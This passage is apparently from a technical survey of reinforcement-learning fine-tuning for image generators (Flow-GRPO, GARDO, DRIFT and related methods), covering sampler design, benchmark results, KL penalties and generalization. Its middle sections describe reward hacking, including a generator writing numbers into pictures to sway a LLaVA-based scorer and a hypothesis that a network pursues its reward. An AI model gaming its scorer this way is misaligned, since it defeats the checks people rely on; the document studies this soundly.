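A steady drift of $-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\log p$, away from the dense regions, would change the density exactly as the spreading does. An equal and opposite drift therefore cancels the spreading.

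For the straight-line model, the gradient $\nabla \log p$ is available from the network. At time $t$, the velocity gives an estimate of the original noise, $\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$, and the gradient equals $-\hat x_1/t$. A step of size $h$ toward the finished picture is then

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - h\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat x_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon$$

The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. The third removes a little more of the estimated old noise, and the fourth adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ to replace it. Individual paths now vary randomly, but at every moment the distribution of half-noisy pictures across many runs, called the *marginal distribution*, is the same as before. The match is exact only for a perfect velocity field and infinitely small steps. With 40 steps, Liu and colleagues could see no difference between pictures from the two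 samplers.

For example, a one-pixel image at $t = 0.8$ might have value 1.0 and predicted velocity 0.5. Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a = 0.7$, which gives $\sigma_t = 1.4$. With a step size of $h = 0.1$, the deterministic sampler always moves the pixel to 0.95. The new sampler subtracts another 0.135, a correction based on the estimated noise of 1.1, and draws the next value from a Gaussian with mean 0.815 and standard deviation 0.44.

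Once each step is Gaussian, everything from DDPO applies. The probability ratio has a simple formula, and the KL penalty for a step is a multiple of the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the trained and base models.

The setting $a$ controls how widely the generator explores. At 0.1, rewards rose slowly. Raising it to 0.7 sped up training, but raising it further to 1.0 brought no more benefit. Much higher values ruined the pictures, so every reward was zero and training failed. The memoryless schedule of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, which makes the finished picture independent of its starting noise, has the same form with $a = \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. At $a = 0.7$, Flow-GRPO adds about a quarter as much noise variance. Its pictures therefore still depend partly on their starting noise, so the KL penalty can bias the optimum in the way described earlier.

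Research teams also differ on whether the pictures in a group should start from the same noise. Wang and colleagues start all 8 pictures from the same noise, so only the noise added during sampling can explain a difference in reward. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) starts each picture from different noise. This gives the group more variety, but part of each picture's advantage then reflects lucky or unlucky starting noise, which training can't change.

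Generating pictures takes up much of the compute in online training. To reduce it, Liu and colleagues used 10 steps per picture during training and returned to 40, without added noise, for the final model. A group of 24 pictures then takes 240 steps instead of 960. The 10-step pictures have shifted colors and blurry details, but this hardly matters for GRPO, since all the pictures in a group share these flaws and only the ranking and spacing of their rewards affect the update. The change made training more than four times as fast with no loss of final reward. Using 5 steps gave no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed training.

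The generator used in training therefore differs slightly from the one people use. Both have the same weights, but they use a different number of steps and different amounts of added noise. The improvement carries over because both samplers follow the same velocity field.

### What Flow-GRPO gained

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards, using 24 GPUs. The counting reward works well with groups because it gives partial credit. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds 4, 4, 3 and 2 in a group of four pictures. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, so training lowers the probability of the picture with three giraffes much less than that of the picture with two.

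The text reward also gives partial credit for signs with only a few wrong characters. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts for this task.

The overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Liu and colleagues chose more training prompts from the categories in which the base model was weak:

| GenEval category | Share of training prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
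| Counting | 29% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Two objects, each with its own color | 18% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Color of one object | 6% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two objects | 6% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| One object | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92, and the average PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31. All three results come from runs with the KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO outperforms GPT-4o's image generator, which scores 0.84 on GenEval. It does on this benchmark, but the comparison favors Flow-GRPO because its reward came from the same detection software that grades the test. The model had not trained on the test prompts, or on versions that only swapped the order of two objects. A later section covers how well the skill extends to new kinds of objects and larger numbers.

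### Later variants

*DanceGRPO* (2025) appeared in the same month as Flow-GRPO, and each paper claims to be the first of its kind. DanceGRPO applies one GRPO framework to both diffusion and flow-matching models, and to both still images and video. It reports gains of up to 181% over baselines on measures that include HPS-v2.1, CLIP score and GenEval. The 181% figure is hard to interpret because it is the largest gain among several measures, and a percentage gain on a learned preference score depends on the score's arbitrary zero point.

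Other researchers have worked on how GRPO divides credit among the steps. Flow-GRPO gives all steps of a picture the same advantage, but the steps don't have equal influence. Under its noise schedule, the gradient of a step's log-probability contains the factor $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$, which is 1/3 at $t=0.9$, when the picture is mostly noise, and 3 at $t=0.1$, when it is nearly finished. The same change in velocity therefore counts nine times as much at the later point, even though the layout forms early. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) starts from the same Gaussian step. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes it as weighting the updates differently at different times.

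GRPO-Guard, also from 2025, corrects a bias in the clipping. When the mean of a Gaussian step moves, the average logarithm of the probability ratio is negative, so a typical ratio lies below 1. According to Nahim and colleagues, the size of this shift varies from step to step. The upper limit of $1+\varepsilon$ is supposed to stop good pictures from being reinforced too far in one batch, but many ratios never reach it. GRPO-Guard rescales the ratios so that both the upper and lower limits take effect, and balances the gradients across steps.

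A more radical change is to stop using step probabilities. Flow-GRPO pushes each predicted step toward the value that the sampler happened to draw, including its fresh noise. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) proves that this is a hidden form of the ordinary matching loss with noisier targets, which raises the variance of the updates and slows training. Its own method takes the finished picture $x_0$, mixes in new noise $x_1$, and multiplies the standard flow-matching loss by the advantage:

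$$A_i\,\big\|(x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

Training makes the network better at denoising pictures with a positive advantage and worse at denoising those with a negative one. The loss is the same as in imitation training, except that its weight can be negative. The paper's abstract claims a speedup of up to 34 times over Flow-GRPO, while Nahim and colleagues give a range of 8 to 24. Both figures show a speedup, which agrees with Choi and colleagues' finding that training is faster when likelihoods are estimated from finished pictures.

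Nahim and colleagues collected the published scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Method | Training steps | GenEval | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Flow-GRPO | 5,600 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,800 | 0.97 | – |
| Advantage-weighted matching | – | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GRPO-Guard | 1,860 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The numbers come from separate papers with different evaluation conditions, so differences of one or two points mean little. Most of the progress since Flow-GRPO has been in speed and stability, because its GenEval score left little room for improvement.

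The group may not be essential, because a well-trained critic can replace it. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, brought back the critic that GRPO had removed. They turned a copy of the generator into a network that predicts the final reward from a half-noisy picture, so that each step gets its own advantage. They made one picture per prompt but used more prompts, so the total number of pictures matched GRPO's. After 300 iterations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance, the critic version scored 0.976 on GenEval and GRPO scored 0.962, while DDPO's training diverged. With three rewards at once, the GenEval gap widened to 0.924 against 0.771, though GRPO stayed slightly ahead on the other two. The critic also needs changes to the network and a warm-up period before it gives usable predictions.

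Kim and Cho kept GRPO but replaced the outside reward with one based on the generator's own predictions, so no person or separate scoring model judges the pictures. Their program adds noise to a finished picture, has the generator predict that noise, and gives a higher reward when the error is smaller. Applied to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this brought object composition and text rendering close to the level of the Large version, which has more than three times as many parameters. But when they trained on all the denoising steps, the generator drifted toward blank pictures, for which the added noise is easy to predict. Kim and Cho avoided this by training only on the last 60% of the steps.

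### One action per image token

GRPO is easier to apply to autoregressive image models. Like language models, they already sample each token from a probability distribution, so trainers don't need to convert the sampler. The state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. *VA-$\pi$* (2025) accordingly treats the whole model as a policy that picks tokens to maximize an expected reward.

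| | Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GRPO on LlamaGen |
|---|---|---|
| Action | the next, less noisy picture | the next image token |
| Actions per picture | 10 during training | 256 for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels |
| Options for each action | a continuous range | 16,384 codebook entries |
| Probability of an action | a Gaussian formula, after adding noise | the network's own output |

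*SimpleAR* (2025) applies GRPO after pretraining and a round of imitation on high-quality data. One reason it gives is *exposure bias*. During imitation, the network predicts each token from the real tokens before it, but when it generates a picture, it predicts from tokens it generated itself. An early mistake can lead to a partial picture unlike anything in the training data, and the errors can then build up. Reinforcement learning trains the network on its own partial pictures, including those with mistakes.

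SimpleAR's objective uses a single probability ratio for the whole picture, which makes the clip much stricter than a limit on each token. If an update makes each of 256 tokens 1% more probable, the ratio is $1.01^{256} \approx 12.8$, far above any usual limit.

*AR-GRPO* (Kuaishou's Klear Team, 2025) applied GRPO to LlamaGen with rewards for perceptual quality, realism and agreement with the requested content. The team trained some models on text prompts and others on category labels, and reports that both kinds improved on the standard LlamaGen models in image quality and human preference.

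*STAGE* (2025) finds that GRPO for autoregressive images is inefficient, unstable and weak at generalizing. *Learning What to Trust* (2025) attributes this instability to contradictory gradients and to erratic changes in how random the token choices are. Contradictory gradients arise easily when all the tokens in a picture share one advantage. Suppose that two pictures in a group have the same patch of blue sky, but only one shows the right number of birds. Training raises the probability of the sky tokens because of the picture with the right count and lowers it because of the other, although the sky affected neither reward. A flow-matching model has the same problem across its steps, but only 10 steps share the reward, compared with 256 tokens in an autoregressive model.

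Some autoregressive systems write a text plan before they draw and train the plan with the same reward, which a later section covers.

### Production models

The clearest link between these experiments and commercial image generators is the reward for text, which Liu and colleagues took from the 2025 technical report on Seedream 2.0, ByteDance's image model. Companies also take part in the research. Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video generator, employs the Klear Team and several of the people behind Flow-GRPO, and members of Tencent's Hunyuan group worked on Pref-GRPO. This doesn't establish that any particular released product was trained with GRPO.

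Outsiders can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether reinforcement learning improved a model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the text score of ByteDance's models rose from 69.86 for Seedream 3.0 to 93.97 for Seedream 4.0. Reinforcement learning with a text reward can produce a gain that large, as Flow-GRPO did on its own test, but better training data or a larger network might too.

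## What goes wrong when the reward is optimized too far?

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, define reward hacking by comparison with the base model. Write $\tilde R$ for the proxy reward, $R$ for the true reward, and $J(p, R)$ for the average reward of a generator $p$. The proxy is hackable if

$$J(p, R) < J(p_{\text{base}}, R)\quad\text{for some } p \text{ that maximizes } J(p, \tilde R)$$

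A generator can get the best possible proxy score and still be worse than the model it started from. Nobody can measure the true reward for pictures, so researchers look at the outputs or score them with models that weren't used in training. They find three kinds of damage, which can occur separately: the pictures look worse, pictures for the same prompt become alike, or a picture gets credit for something it doesn't show.

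### Pictures that get worse

The clearest example is the reward for large JPEG files. When Black and colleagues trained on it for too long, the model produced only high-frequency noise. The high scores were correct, because noise produces large files, but the reward didn't depend on whether the picture showed an animal.

Trainers can check a learned reward against a second scorer. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward, the aesthetic score for the prompt "four wolves in the park" eventually fell, though the pictures still looked good after 20,000 scored samples. They call this significant overoptimization, but not severe or unreasonably fast. A drop like this suggests overoptimization but doesn't prove it. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt and favors artwork, so its score could also fall because a picture shows four wolves correctly and looks less like a painting.

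The runs that Liu and colleagues made with and without a KL penalty cover three rewards. To measure quality, they used prompts from DrawBench, which test general ability instead of the trained skill:

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
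| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the GenEval and text runs lost quality on every measure and gained almost nothing on the trained task. Each reward checks a narrow property, and without a penalty the objective doesn't depend on any other property of the picture. For example, the GenEval program gives the full score to any picture in which the detector finds the right objects in the right places, even if the background is blurry. In the tilted formula, pictures with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the base model, so a penalty tends to preserve whatever the reward doesn't measure.

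The penalty isn't a complete fix. The aesthetic score still fell slightly in both runs, and Liu and colleagues report occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

### Pictures that become alike

When the model was trained on PickScore without the penalty, its outputs converged on a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly the same picture. With the penalty, the outputs stayed varied. The table doesn't show this difference because every measure in it scores one picture at a time. In the PickScore rows, quality appeared to hold up with or without the penalty, but Liu and colleagues suspect this is partly because the measures overlap with PickScore.

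The same thing had happened with DDPO. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) fine-tuned a face generator on the aesthetic reward, then generated 1,000 faces from both the tuned model and the base model, using the same seeds. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, and the tuned model's faces clustered tightly around the base model's highest-scoring face.

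To find where in the sampling process variety was lost, Barceló and colleagues started sampling with the tuned model and switched to the base model partway through. Changes in the early, noisy steps, which settle broad features such as face shape and hair type, had the largest effect on the final picture. Their remedy therefore trains mostly on later steps. It adds noise to a finished picture up to an intermediate step, then applies DDPO only from there on. They report that this kept more variety than ordinary DDPO without lowering the average reward. The method suits rewards for texture and finish better than rewards for counting, because the number of objects in a picture depends on its layout.

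He et al. measured the loss of diversity. They used DINOv3, a vision network, to turn each picture into a list of features, then averaged the distances between pictures for the same prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 21.84 before training. Without a penalty, training on the GenEval reward lowered this to 15.60 and training on the text reward lowered it to 18.15, even though many different pictures can earn the maximum score on either reward.

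### Pictures that fool the scorer

Black and colleagues also used their reward based on LLaVA's descriptions to train a model on prompts that specified a number of animals. The generator began to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. The writing apparently influenced LLaVA's count of the turtles. Researchers call it a *typographic attack* when text in a picture changes a vision model's output about that picture.

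A milder change appeared with prompts for animals riding bikes or washing dishes. Nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, although the reward had no explicit term for style. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals doing such things may mostly have been cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognize the content of simple, cartoon-like pictures more easily. Under the second explanation, the model would again be adapting its pictures to the scorer, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

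The turtle model's captions can be explained without assuming that the network represented LLaVA, its judge, or intended to mislead it. Posters and book covers have words on them, so a model trained on web pictures will sometimes produce a few garbled words. When these happened to resemble the requested number, LLaVA's description matched the prompt better, and the update made similar pictures more likely. After many rounds, captions were common.

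Suppose someone used best-of-$n$ selection on the base model, before reward fine-tuning, drawing many pictures and keeping the ones whose LLaVA descriptions best matched the prompt. With enough pictures, the ones kept would probably include captioned turtles too. This procedure doesn't change the network, so the captions would succeed only because of a flaw in the judge and the pressure of selection. Training applies the same kind of pressure and stores the result in the weights. But a network that did model its judge might produce the same captions, so the pictures alone can't rule out that the trained network does this.

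### Four rewards with the same blind spot

Hong and colleagues compared how different rewards fail on one generator. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image model, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the two combined, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

Training on each reward mostly raised that reward's own score and those of similar scorers. Training the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but it lowered the scores for correct composition and produced vivid, oversaturated pictures. The metrics collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or on ORM made objects match the prompt better, but scenes became simpler and the preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains, but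 the colors stayed too strong.

All four models also produced malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers could detect such artifacts, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one that people judged free of artifacts and one with artifacts. A scorer gets one point for rating the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

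| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

On this many pairs, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%. HPS is within that range, and the aesthetic predictor is slightly below it, so training on the aesthetic predictor may even favor malformed objects. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 71% of the pairs. In the rest, it scored the clean picture higher 78% of the time. It checks whether a tennis racket is present, so a warped racket can score as well as a normal one.

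DeQA's 51% also limits what we can conclude from the Flow-GRPO experiments, which used DeQA as one of their main quality measures. DeQA is sensitive to blur and damaged texture, so a penalized run that scores 4.01 has avoided those faults, but the resulting model could still generate people with three arms.

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' own addition. The reward is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unintended artifacts. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question by collecting labeled pictures that the model misjudged under the current wording, proposing revisions, and keeping the wordings that produced the best agreement with the labels. This took only about 200 pictures. Hong and colleagues don't state whether the 202 test pairs were separate from these pictures, so the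 80% may be somewhat too high.

They then added ArtifactReward to each training setup and tested the models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce a picture of mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each picture on consistency with the prompt (70% of the overall score), realism (20%) and aesthetic quality (10%).

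| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

Even without ArtifactReward, all four versions of the small model beat their base model, despite the malformed objects. If WISE were the true reward, none of them would count as hacked under He and colleagues' definition. But training the large model on HPS lowered its overall score, and training it on the detector left the score unchanged. HPS raised the large model's aesthetic rating from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47. A weak model seems to have more to gain from an imperfect reward, though two model sizes are too few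 to establish a trend. On EvalAlign, a separate benchmark for how faithfully pictures match reality, the HPS and ORM models scored slightly below the base model at both sizes.

Adding ArtifactReward raised the realism rating in every setup but usually lowered the aesthetic rating. ArtifactReward is still a proxy that misjudges about one pair in five, and harder training against it would probably expose its flaws too.

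### Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

Black and colleagues used early stopping instead of a penalty, citing Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) in defense. They read that paper as suggesting that existing remedies, including KL penalties, may in practice be equivalent to early stopping. If so, a penalty would only slow the optimization, and runs that reached the same reward would produce equally good pictures with or without the penalty.

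Liu and colleagues disagree. Their learning curves show penalized runs reaching the same high rewards as unpenalized ones while keeping image quality, though more slowly. The final scores in the table above are weaker evidence than the curves, because an unpenalized run's images can keep getting worse after it reaches its top reward. A fair test compares the images from each run when it first reaches the same reward.

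Another team's results come close to that test. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, the method that reweights the ordinary flow-matching loss, and checked the pictures with HPSv3:

| Run | Training steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| $\beta = 0.04$ | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
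| $\beta = 0.04$ | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

At 1,200 steps, the penalized run was four points behind the unpenalized one on GenEval, but its HPSv3 score was far higher. If the two remedies were equivalent, the penalized run would have to lose nearly all of that quality advantage while gaining the last four points. That seems unlikely, so the evidence for image generators favors Liu and colleagues. But the penalized run also got worse between 400 and 1,200 steps on HPSv3 and four other measures of quality and agreement with the prompt, so users of a penalty still have to decide when to stop training.

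The penalty for moving away from the base model slows training. In a counting task with one to nine objects, He and colleagues trained each run for 2,000 steps. The base model was right 28% of the time. Accuracy rose to 41% with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.04$, 56% with $\beta = 0.01$, and 77% with no penalty. They explain that the penalty grows as the generator moves away from the base model, until it outweighs the reward. It also keeps the generator close to a model that is often bad at the task the trainers want to improve.

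### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

GARDO, He and colleagues' method, starts from the observation that a penalty is useful only where the proxy reward is wrong. To guess where that is, the program asks whether other scorers agree. Let $w$ be the share of the batch that a picture beats on a given scorer. The picture's uncertainty is

$$U(x) = w_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \text{mean}\big(w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x),\, w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big)$$

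Suppose the proxy is text accuracy, and one picture beats 95% of the batch on it but only 20% on the aesthetic predictor and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is the proxy score minus the mean of the other two, or $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$. Another picture with the same text score beats 90% and 80% of the batch on the other scorers, so its uncertainty is 0.10. GARDO applies the KL penalty to the first picture but not to the second. It penalizes about 10% of the pictures and adjusts that share during training.

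The method also replaces the reference model with the current generator after 100 updates, or sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. The penalty limits only how far the generator moves between replacements, so over a long run the generator can drift any distance from the original base model, as it can with DDPO's clipping.

A third change protects variety by multiplying each positive advantage by the picture's distance to the most similar picture in its group, measured with DINOv3 features. If two pictures both have an advantage of +1 and their distances are 0.05 and 0.40, the more unusual one counts eight times as much. The program leaves negative advantages unchanged, so low-scoring pictures get no benefit from being unusual.

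He et al. compared these runs with GRPO on GenEval after 2,000 steps. The runs in rows two to four use no part of GARDO except where noted. Two of them don't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by it inflates tiny reward differences.

| Run | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
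| No penalty, no division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| $\beta = 0.01$, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity weight | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as the unpenalized run and recovered most of the lost quality, though HPSv3 and PickScore stayed slightly below the base model's values. In a run on text accuracy, extending GARDO's training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51, which fits a slow drift away from the base model.

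The diversity score of 24.95 deserves less weight because it uses the same DINOv3 features that training rewarded, so it is no longer an independent check. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval in 400 steps and a high HPSv3 score of 12.17, but its diversity score was 14.57, a third below the base model's.

He et al. also tried the more obvious approach of training on all three scorers, with a weight of 0.8 for text accuracy and 0.1 each for the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Text accuracy then rose much more slowly than with GARDO, which uses the two extra scorers only to decide where the penalty applies.

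### Rewarding variety

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that a KL penalty has trouble restoring diversity once it is lost, because training computes the penalty on pictures the generator currently makes. (A Dirac delta is a distribution with all its probability at one point, here a single picture.) If the generator has almost stopped making photographs of cats, hardly any batch contains one, and the other batches provide no signal that would make photographs more common. This argument applies less strongly to the per-step penalty in Flow-GRPO, which also pulls the generator toward the base model at the noisiest steps, before the picture has become a photograph or a drawing.

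DRIFT makes three changes to GRPO. One is to generate twice as many pictures as needed and keep a cluster of similar ones, which removes pictures with unusually high or low rewards. In ordinary GRPO, a rare success has a large advantage and can dominate the update. Discarding it slows the collapse, but presumably also slows learning on prompts where successes are rare.

The second change adds noise to the prompt. A text-to-image model receives the prompt as a list of numbers $e$, and DRIFT replaces it at step $t$ with

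$$\tilde e_t = \sqrt{w(t)}\,e + \eta\sqrt{1-w(t)}\;n$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise, $\eta$ sets its strength, and $w(t)$ rises as denoising proceeds. The disturbance is therefore greatest while the layout is forming and fades as the details appear.

Finally, DRIFT adds a bonus for variety. At each denoising step, the bonus is $\gamma\,d(x_{t-1}) - d(x_t)$, where $d$ measures how much a picture differs from the others in its group and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. In the discounted sum of these bonuses, the intermediate terms cancel. Liu, Li and colleagues set the diversity of the starting noise to zero, which leaves $\gamma^T d(x_0)$, a bonus for a finished picture that differs from its group. They multiply it by a weight $\lambda$ and add it to the reward.

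The paper presents a theorem that this bonus doesn't change which policy is best. But the standard guarantee for such bonuses requires them to cancel completely by the end, and here they don't. Suppose that $\lambda\gamma^T = 0.5$. A picture with a reward of 1.00 and a difference of 0.1 gets a total of 1.05, while one with a reward of 0.95 and a difference of 0.4 gets 1.15, so the bonus reverses their order. The bonus therefore changes the training objective, which may be worthwhile and is probably part of why the method works.

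In tests with several reward models, Liu, Li and colleagues report that DRIFT produces 4% to 81% more diversity than competing methods at the same level of reward, and 14% to 56% better alignment with the task at the same level of diversity. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the reward and on the method it is compared with. They describe DRIFT as reducing collapse, not eliminating it.

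## What does success on unseen prompts show about what the model has learned?

Reward training often uses only a few dozen prompts, yet it also changes the pictures a generator makes for other prompts. Black and colleagues found this hard to explain, because one might expect fine-tuning to change only the pictures for the training prompts. They compare it to language models that became more capable in other languages after instruction training almost entirely in English.

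A generator could score well on new prompts because it has picked up a painterly look, because it counts objects better, or because it searches for pictures that its scorer would rate highly. Each of these would lead to failures in different cases, so where the generator succeeds and fails is evidence about what training changed.

### How far the gains carry

Black and colleagues trained their aesthetic model on 45 common animals. During training, they measured its reward on 38 other animals and on 50 everyday objects, such as toasters, chairs and coffee cups. The gain carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects. They plot these results as curves and give no final scores.

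The other test of transfer used the model trained on LLaVA's descriptions, with 45 animals and three activities. After training, it could draw "a capybara washing dishes", which has a new animal, and "a duck taking an exam", which has a new activity. The evidence is a set of example pictures, not a success rate.

That model's training prompts included "a dolphin riding a bike", which the base model never drew correctly. Black and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they credit the improvement entirely to training on other prompts. Their reward is a graded similarity between two texts, so a picture of a dolphin next to a bike could score higher than one of a dolphin alone, even though both fail, and the model could learn from that difference. But each iteration had only about two pictures per prompt (256 pictures for 135 prompts), so most of what the model learned about animals on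 bikes must have come from animals other than dolphins.

Liu and colleagues provide better measurements. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on 60 object classes and tested it on 20 others. They also trained it to draw two, three or four objects, then asked for five or six.

| Test | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New object classes, overall | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| New classes: counting | 0.53 | 0.86 |
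| New classes: position | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| New classes: two objects, each with its own color | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Five or six objects | 0.13 | 0.48 |

The 20 classes were new only to the reward training. The base model already drew single objects from these classes correctly 96% of the time, so reward training didn't have to teach it what they look like.

The score for larger numbers was only 0.48, but the base model was also much worse at those numbers. One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of success, meaning successes per failure. For five or six objects, the odds rose from 0.15 to 0.92, a factor of 6.2. For counting objects from new classes, they rose by a factor of 5.4. In the main GenEval test, where the objects and numbers were familiar, they rose by a factor of 19. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to larger numbers and new classes, but far from all of it.

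Liu and colleagues also tested their main GenEval model on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relationships. The largest gain was in placing objects in two dimensions, a skill the reward had targeted, where the score rose from 0.285 to 0.545. The score for numbers rose from 0.593 to 0.675, while the score for textures, which the reward never measured, fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

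Other training methods give similar results. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) trained on the gradient of the scorer and found gains on new animals and on held-out prompts from the HPSv2 collection. The HPSv2 test is easy because the held-out prompts were chosen at random, so they describe the same kinds of picture as the training prompts. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) used test prompts that differed more from the training set. It trained on 45 simple animal prompts and tested on 500 complex prompts from Pick-a-Pic users, and the tuned model still earned higher rewards than the original.

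### Style, skill or pursuit of reward

The simplest explanation for success on unseen prompts is a *general style*, meaning that training has shifted nearly all of the generator's pictures toward a look that happens to score well. Another is an *improved skill*, such as counting or placing objects, which the generator applies whenever a prompt calls for it. The third is *pursuit of reward*, in which the network contains some representation of what scores well and steers each picture toward it. A single model could combine all three, but the explanations lead to different predictions.

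| | General style | Improved skill | Pursuit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen prompts | Higher scores wherever the scorer likes the style | Higher scores where the prompt needs the skill | Higher scores wherever the internal representation is accurate |
| Prompts where the style lowers the score | The style stays and the score falls | The skill still works, whatever the style | The generator drops the style |
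| New reward after training, generator not informed | Same pictures as before | Same pictures as before | Same pictures as before |
| New reward after training, prompt describes it | Same style | Better only if the new reward needs the same skill | Pictures shift toward the new reward, if the network can use the description |

The third row follows from the earlier point that swapping the scorer doesn't affect a frozen generator, even one that searches internally for high-scoring pictures. We can learn something from changing the reward only if the generator receives information about the new one. Even then, a network that pursues a fixed copy of the old reward wouldn't respond, so a generator that fails to adapt may still be pursuing that copy.

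Style alone is enough to explain Black and colleagues' aesthetic results. A network that tended to make artistic drawings would score higher on the LAION predictor for almost any subject. The weaker transfer to toasters is consistent with a style learned on animals, but also with an internal representation of the reward that is less accurate for toasters, so it doesn't show which of these the network learned.

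Style can't explain Liu and colleagues' results on position. If half the prompts ask for a bench to the left of a bear and half for a bench to the right of one, a generator that ignores "left" and "right" and always uses the same arrangement can satisfy only half of them. The trained model's score of 0.84 on new classes means that it uses those words much better than before. The results on counting are less clear. A detector can count objects more easily when they stand apart on a plain background, and Hong and colleagues found that training on a detector made scenes simpler. A tidier layout could account for part of the gain even if the generator were no better at producing the requested number of objects.

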